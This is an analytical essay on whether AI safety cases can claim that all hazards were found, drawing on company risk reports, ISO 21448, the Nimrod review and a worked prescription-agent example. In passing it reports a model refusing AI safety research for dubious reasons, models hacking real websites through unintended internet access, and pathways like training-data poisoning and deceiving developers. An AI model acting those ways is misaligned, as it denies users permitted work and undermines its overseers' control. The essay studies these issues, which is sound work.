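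More cautious forecasters might not have done better. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were known for expecting very fast progress, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* they call the recent acceleration of AI research by AI "very unexpected" and estimate that it is five months ahead of their own aggressive scenario, *AI 2027*.

The best models are now too capable for an inability argument about cyberattacks to work. Anthropic and OpenAI don't claim that their models are too weak to help break widely used cryptography. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks. A developer who relies on those safeguards also has to claim to have found all the ways around them.

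### Detecting and stopping unlisted hazards in use

In the remaining argument, the developer accepts that the list of hazards is incomplete, but claims that when an unlisted hazard appears, somebody will notice it and stop the agent before it does much harm.

This requires a visible sign before the harm, a monitor that recognises the sign even though nobody described it in advance, enough time to act, and a safe way to stop. The invented test result is a promising case. A simple program could count how often the agent changes a record. Because the count was zero during the pilot, the first change would raise an alarm, even if nobody knew what the agent was doing or why. The developer could then restore the record, provided that no doctor had used it yet.

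Monitoring works poorly in the blood thinner case. The agent gives its advice in one ordinary-looking sentence, and the next sign of trouble may be a missed renewal a month later or a stroke. Monitoring is better suited to harms that build up slowly or can be reversed than to sudden, permanent ones, which often matter most.

The number of people hurt depends on how quickly the developer expands the service. Suppose an unlisted hazard affects one conversation in 1,000, and staff need three days to notice it and switch the agent off. The hazard would affect about 15 patients at 5,000 conversations a day, compared with an expected 0.15 at 50 a day. A slow start is therefore one of the few parts of the safety case that limit the damage from hazards nobody has thought of.

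Utah's pilot starts this way. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. But an equally rare hazard would have a 61% chance of affecting none of the first 500 patients, so the physicians could review every case correctly and still have no chance to see it before moving to weekly samples.

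Stopping a system can also cause harm. If the developer switches off the prescription agent and has no physicians ready to take over, patients run out of tablets. Other hazards may be impossible to switch off. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses before releasing the models, reported them promptly and kept the methods secret, which is about as good as detection gets. They still expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to safer encryption.

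Nobody can test a monitor directly on hazards that nobody has imagined, but the developer could ask an outside group to invent ten hazards and insert them into a copy of the service without telling the people who built the monitor. As with other planted flaws, a poor score would be stronger evidence against the monitor than a good score would be for it.

### Unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448

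ISO 21448, a standard for car makers published in 2022, makes unlisted hazards part of the safety argument. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of driver assistance and automated driving, which means dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera can't recognise a pedestrian against a low sun, or a driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous, which gives four areas:

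| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers shrink area 2 by improving the design, restricting where the car may drive itself, and testing the scenarios they know. They shrink area 3 by searching for scenarios they don't know, using long drives on public roads and randomised simulations. When they find one, it moves into area 2, and they try to make it safe. The manufacturer has to argue that the risk remaining in area 3 is acceptably low, but it never has to claim that area 3 is empty. It also has to keep watching after the cars are on sale.

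This target is close to what Lewis and colleagues asked of nuclear engineers in 1978, and it is much better than a complete list. The amount of test driving it requires is also easy to calculate. If the manufacturer will tolerate one serious event in 100 million kilometres, then by the 3/n bound it needs about 300 million kilometres without one, on roads like those where customers will drive.

The method depends on several features of driving. A car performs one task, and the manufacturer can specify the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive. Kilometres are a natural measure of exposure, and collisions are easy to notice. Next year's traffic will be mostly like this year's, so once engineers have dealt with a scenario, their solution usually keeps working.

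A general-purpose model has none of these. Its users ask for anything from legal advice to computer code, and no unit measures that use the way kilometres measure driving. Bad advice may cause harm months later and somewhere else. Some users deliberately search for area 3 scenarios and reuse the ones they find. Area 3 can also grow, because a new tool or a stronger model adds scenarios that did not exist when testing began. A developer could therefore fix 1,000 hazards without knowing whether more or fewer remain than before.

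Roads and cars change too. Electric scooters appeared in many cities within a few years, and cars receive software updates, which is why the standard requires monitoring in the field. A model with open-ended abilities differs in degree, but the difference is very large. An electric scooter is another moving object for the car to avoid, whereas the ability to write programs gave the prescription agent a new kind of action.

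The standard's approach works much better for a single, restricted use. With eight questions, three actions and 20 drugs, the developer can use renewal requests instead of kilometres as the unit of measurement, and can follow up with patients to find harms missing from the records. The developer could set a tolerable rate of harm, search for unknown scenarios, and report how often it still finds new ones. Replacing the model would reset the count of clean requests to zero.

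## Writing and reviewing the claim for a frontier AI model

Companies that sell general-purpose models can't restrict them as tightly as the prescription agent is restricted. Instead, they choose a few severe risks and assess those in depth, so the completeness claim depends on how they chose the risks.

### How AI companies choose the risks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for four risks. The first two are known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The third is sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. The fourth is automated research that could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain how it chose the risks it assessed.

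The first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), gives priority to risks that are likely, would do great damage, and that AI would clearly contribute to. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or fairly harmless, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. Anthropic also considers whether work on one risk would help with others, and whether there would be early warning. Other teams deal with matters such as child safety, self-harm and political bias. Anthropic thinks concentrating on a few risks will produce better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin".

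These criteria are a sensible way to rank risks somebody has already thought of, but they don't help anyone think of new ones, and the comparison with history counts against any harm that has never happened.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar filter. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or irreversible. The three risks that met these criteria were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Requiring a risk to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but it excludes any hazard that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI partly made up for this by keeping a second list of risks for further research. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 started from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, so it did not start from a complete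 list either.

The choice of hazards can vary considerably even within one company. Anthropic's spring 2025 policy named cyber operations as an ability to investigate, but the current table of thresholds omits them. Yet offensive cyber operations are one of four priorities in a regulatory framework that Anthropic has proposed to government.

### A claim that the threat modelling is sufficient

Anthropic's second report, from August 2026, lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or undermining decisions within major governments. It states its adequacy premise explicitly as one of the supporting claims, "Threat modeling is sufficient".

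In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the eight pathways are plausible but denies that ruling them out rules out everything else. Thezvi argues that they would be better evidence if they were a "held out test set", meaning that Anthropic had not had them in mind when it built its safeguards. This is a good point, because safeguards designed against eight known pathways will probably do well against those eight, and that gives little information about how they would do against a ninth.

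thezvi also objects that this part of the August report leaves out honest mistakes and careless code. The February report had included "more innocent mistakes" in its description of sabotage. The narrower definition makes the claim easier to defend, but a model doesn't need bad intentions to do damage. During one evaluation, according to thezvi, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only later, in a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

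METR, an outside reviewer, found another gap. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the February argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. The July policy does cover this danger, because it counts a doubling of the pace of progress as crossing the threshold if AI probably caused the doubling.

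Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. The trust didn't ask for one in August. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports for making the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

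### What European and Californian law require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For the most capable models, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

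The company must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists candidates using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. It then analyses the candidates, decides which are serious and widespread enough to count as "systemic", and describes how each of those could lead to harm.

The company has to look beyond the fixed list, which goes further than ranking known risks. But the five types are nearly as broad as HAZOP's "other than", and the code doesn't prescribe a method such as STPA for searching them, so two companies could both comply and produce very different lists. A reviewer can still learn a lot by asking which candidates the company rejected and why. Anthropic handles legal duties in separate documents, so it may search more widely than its own policy requires.

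California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It does not require developers to search for other kinds of incident. Strokes caused by the prescription agent's advice would happen to one patient at a time, so even a large number might never count as catastrophic.

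| Risk | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Yes | For research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
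| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately | No |

The lists serve different purposes, so the differences aren't necessarily mistakes. But a company can't defend its own list by saying that everyone agrees on it.

### Criticism of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues object that the literature on AI safety cases presents a model as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it at deployment. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not because planes didn't crash during tests. A proper safety case for an AI model would also cover decisions made before and during training, such as how to limit its knowledge of weapons, and would continue until the developer retired the model.

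The objection is fair, but the analogy is limited because an engine's designers decide what each part is for, whereas AI developers discover a model's abilities only by testing it and may miss some even then (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *Declare and Justify*). Careful decisions during training therefore can't replace tests afterwards.

Those tests are also becoming less informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report on an unreleased model, in which Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

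Anthropic has some evidence that its tests find ordinary problems. The February report says that the non-catastrophic faults Anthropic saw in released models had generally shown up first in testing. The closest case to an exception was that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic missed this, but Britain's AI Security Institute found it before release. Comparing test results with later experience is useful, but it can't show how well the tests find catastrophic faults, which nobody has yet seen in use.

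The second objection from Feakins and colleagues is that nobody has settled which hazardous events a developer must identify, or who should decide. One influential definition covers only harm amounting to thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, which would exclude flattery that harms a user's mental health. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that sometimes pursues the wrong goal becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches that scale.

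Their own worked example examines two hazardous events, a model helping with weapons and a model deceiving its developers about its aims, to support the conclusion that the model will not lead to a catastrophe. They present the example only as an illustration, but two events can't support a conclusion about every catastrophe without a further claim that no other events could lead to one.

Mylius attributes the difficulty to the unstructured searches for risks in companies' 2024 and 2025 frameworks, such as workshops and internal discussions. Mylius recommends that companies publish whatever method they use so that outsiders can judge claims about risk. Anthropic has since published its criteria for choosing risks, which helps, but readers still can't repeat the search.

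Barnett and Thiergart propose a law requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind safety claims based on tests, except for details that could help an attacker, and to justify them to independent experts. They identify ten such assumptions. The first is that the developer has considered every relevant threat. If the experts weren't convinced, development would have to stop.

That could stop a great deal. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the assumption about threats when the danger comes from people, because specialists may be able to find every route that criminals would find. The assumption is much harder to justify when a model acts on its own, since the model may notice routes that no human has considered. They call justifying it infeasible for future models that act on their own. Someone who thinks the benefits of AI justify some unexamined risk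 will reject the halt, but could still accept the duty to publish.

The usual reply, that effort should go to the worst risks first, is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that the list of hazards is complete. It also assumes that the company has recognised which hazards are the worst. Mylius agrees that when a company has identified hazards of particular concern, it should work on preventing those instead of trying to cover everything. An hour spent making it harder to build a biological weapon may well save more lives than an hour spent finding another minor fault.

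### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

Charles Haddon-Cave's review, published in October 2009, concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct in a bay next to a fuel tank. The danger had built up over twenty years. The original design put the duct in the bay, a cooling system added around 1979 increased the use of its hot air in flight, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment fitted in 1989 created a new way for fuel to escape.

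The aircraft had a safety case that should have dealt with this. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. When BAE presented the work as complete in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately withheld this from the ministry. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

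The ministry's Nimrod team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and wrongly classified one of them, the risk of fire from the hot duct, as "tolerable". The fatal hazard was therefore in the log, but the safety case "missed the key dangers", as Haddon-Cave put it, in the sense that nobody recognised how serious this one was. A claim that all hazards had been identified could have been true of this fire without preventing any deaths.

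Anyone with the hazard log could also have seen that the work was unfinished by spending an afternoon counting the open and unclassified entries. A reviewer should therefore read the log before the argument, and treat an unclassified hazard as one that nobody has analysed.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork and were likely to write a favourable one whatever the state of the aircraft. An AI company that has released several models without a catastrophe could make the same assumption based on a much shorter record.

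The review recommended calling such documents "risk cases", to remind authors that their job was to look for danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably have changed little unless authors also had to write down their doubts.

### Ways of stating doubt

Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and two colleagues proposed in 2011 splitting a safety case into two arguments. The safety argument explains how the engineers have controlled each hazard. The confidence argument explains why a reader should believe each step of the safety argument, and what weaknesses remain. The people writing the safety case mark each place where the safety argument relies on an inference, a piece of evidence or background information, and link it to its own part of the confidence argument.

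This is particularly useful for completeness, because a hazard log often enters a safety case as background information that nobody argues for. If the log had a mark beside it, the prescription agent's developer would have to explain why the 60 cells were the right ones to examine. But the developer would then have two arguments to keep up to date, and a busy reader may skip the second.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University went further with eliminative argumentation, which builds a case by finding reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and removing them. Defeaters come in three kinds, illustrated below for the claim that the developer's grid contains every way the agent can injure a patient.

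| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A patient had a stroke after following advice that fits no cell |
| Undermining | The evidence | The pharmacists who checked the grid had also drawn it |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Examining every cell doesn't show that there are no other ways |

The authors record progress as a pair of numbers, writing 8\|10 when they have removed eight of ten listed doubts. This doesn't mean the claim is 80% likely to be true, because either remaining doubt could be enough to defeat it. The list can also be incomplete. A developer who thinks of only two doubts and removes both can report 2\|2, which looks better than 8\|10 even though the search may have been much worse.

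John Rushby's work with Robin Bloomfield sets the most demanding standard. It requires a safety case to be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have looked for doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible new information would change the decision. They may accept remaining doubts if the risk is small enough.

Rushby's standard, that no new information would change the decision, is close to impossible to meet for a general-purpose model. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography were new information that could change the decision on any system protected only by encryption. But the standard is still useful if the authors use it to ask which discoveries would change the decision. They can then look for those discoveries now and write down the ones that should reopen the case later.

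In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods of combining all these doubts into one number and showed that the methods can give implausible results. The inventors had mostly supported them with a single example in which the answer looked reasonable, rather than with experiments or historical cases.

Completeness is especially hard to capture in this way because leaving out the most worrying hazard makes the safety case look stronger, whether the developer averages its confidence levels or multiplies them. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that it has controlled each of nine hazards, but only 50% confident about a tenth. The average is 94% and the product is 46%. If the developer deletes the tenth hazard from the list, the average rises to 99% and the product to 91%.

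### The claim for the prescription agent, rewritten

Suppose the developer has again limited the agent to eight approved questions and three actions, and made the patient's record read-only. In the first draft of its safety case, the developer writes, "All hazards have been identified." A reviewer can't check this claim because it doesn't specify which harms it covers or where anybody looked for them. The longer version below, which uses invented figures, is specific enough to check.

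| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | This claim covers version 4 of the agent, with its present language model, handling up to 50 renewals a day for adults at three clinics. The harm is an injury from taking an unsuitable drug, going without a needed one, or acting on a message from the agent. |
| Space | The agent can give 12 commands: eight questions, three actions and one emergency message. A conventional program blocks all other output. Pharmacists examined each command for each of 20 drugs, in each of the four ways a command can be unsafe. They recorded a reason for all 960 cells, including those without a hazard. |
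| Exclusions | We did not examine theft of records, which the clinics' security team handles, or dispensing errors, which the pharmacy handles. |
| Independent check | Two nurses and a physician, who had not seen the grid, listed 30 hazards from complaints and incident reports. The pharmacists' list of 60 already contained 27 of them. We added the other three. |
| Estimate of what is missing | Comparing the two lists suggests that at least four hazards are still missing. Doctors followed up 3,000 randomly chosen renewals and found no injury from an unlisted hazard, so we are 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. |
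| Events that reopen the claim | We will review the claim if we change the model, a tool, a command or a drug; if an injury or complaint fits no cell; if any output gets past the blocking program; if a regulator issues a new warning about one of the drugs; or after six months. The clinics' medical director can stop the agent at any time. |

The check by the nurses and physician enlarged the space, which the pharmacists had started with 11 commands and 880 cells. One hazard on the second list was a patient who types that they have chest pain and then waits for an answer. None of the 11 commands told anyone to call an ambulance, so the hazard had no cell. Restricting the agent had removed the dangerous advice about blood thinners, but also any useful reply to an emergency. The developer added a fixed emergency message, which brought the total to 960 cells.

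The estimate limits how fast the service can grow, because at 5,000 renewals a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about five injured patients daily. The developer doesn't expect the true rate to be that high, but has no evidence yet that it is lower. The claim also covers the hazards but not all of their causes. A record that lacks a recent prescription could still lead to an unsafe approval, so the developer has to measure how often records are out of date.

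The developer names somebody responsible for each hazard it excludes. Otherwise, it has noticed the hazard without assigning it to anyone.

A company with a general-purpose model could use the same six parts to write a claim about a narrower harm, such as deaths from a biological weapon. The example by Buhl and colleagues already includes some of them. It states the conditions under which the safety case holds, and its evidence includes a report on how the developer identified risks, with external verification. The space would be the hardest part to write, because such a model isn't restricted to 12 commands.

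Safeguard failures, as well as new models, should reopen a claim. Between its regular reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. Neither rule would apply if someone forgot to switch on a safeguard. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons didn't run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report, published during that period, listed such filters among the company's protections.

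### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer can ask the following questions in this order and stop at the first answer that calls for rejection.

| Question | Answer that should cause rejection |
|---|---|
| 1. Which system, use and harm does the claim cover? | "The model is safe", or a claim about an earlier version |
| 2. What list or space did you search? | "Everything", or a list whose last entry is "other" |
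| 3. May I see the full record, including the places where you found nothing? | A record of problems only, or one with open or unclassified hazards that the authors count as finished |
| 4. Why does that space contain every way the harm can happen? | The number of cells, tests or hours, or the team's qualifications |
| 5. What did you leave out, and who is dealing with it? | "Nothing", or an exclusion with nobody responsible for it |
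| 6. Who searched without seeing your list, and what did they add? | "Nobody", or an adviser who only approved the finished document |
| 7. How much is probably still missing? | "None", or a figure without a method |
| 8. What finding would have made you withdraw the claim? | "We can't think of one" |
| 9. What will reopen the claim, and who can stop the system? | "The next scheduled review", or a person who would be penalised for stopping it |

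The third question comes early because it takes little effort and would have exposed the flaws in the Nimrod safety case. The fourth takes the most expertise, and a fluent author can easily respond to it with evidence that only answers the third. If the developer replies that pharmacists examined all 960 cells, the reviewer should ask again why there are only 960. A good answer would describe the program that blocks all other output, and tests in which outsiders tried to get other output past it.

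For the sixth question, the reviewer should talk to the people who did the independent search and ask to see the list they wrote before they saw the developer's. Checking that the developer followed its own procedure isn't a substitute. About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, but under its policy this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The separate external reviews of its risk reports cover the reasoning, so they are the better place to ask what the company has missed, although the policy doesn't list that question among their topics.

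Anthropic's published documents would do fairly well on some of these questions. They identify the models and harms they cover and explain why other risks get less attention, and outside critics have found a real gap in them. They would do worst on the fourth question, because arguing that each of eight plausible pathways is unlikely doesn't show that there isn't a ninth. Anthropic could give a better answer by asking a group that hadn't seen the eight to write its own list, then publishing every pathway that appeared only on that group's list.
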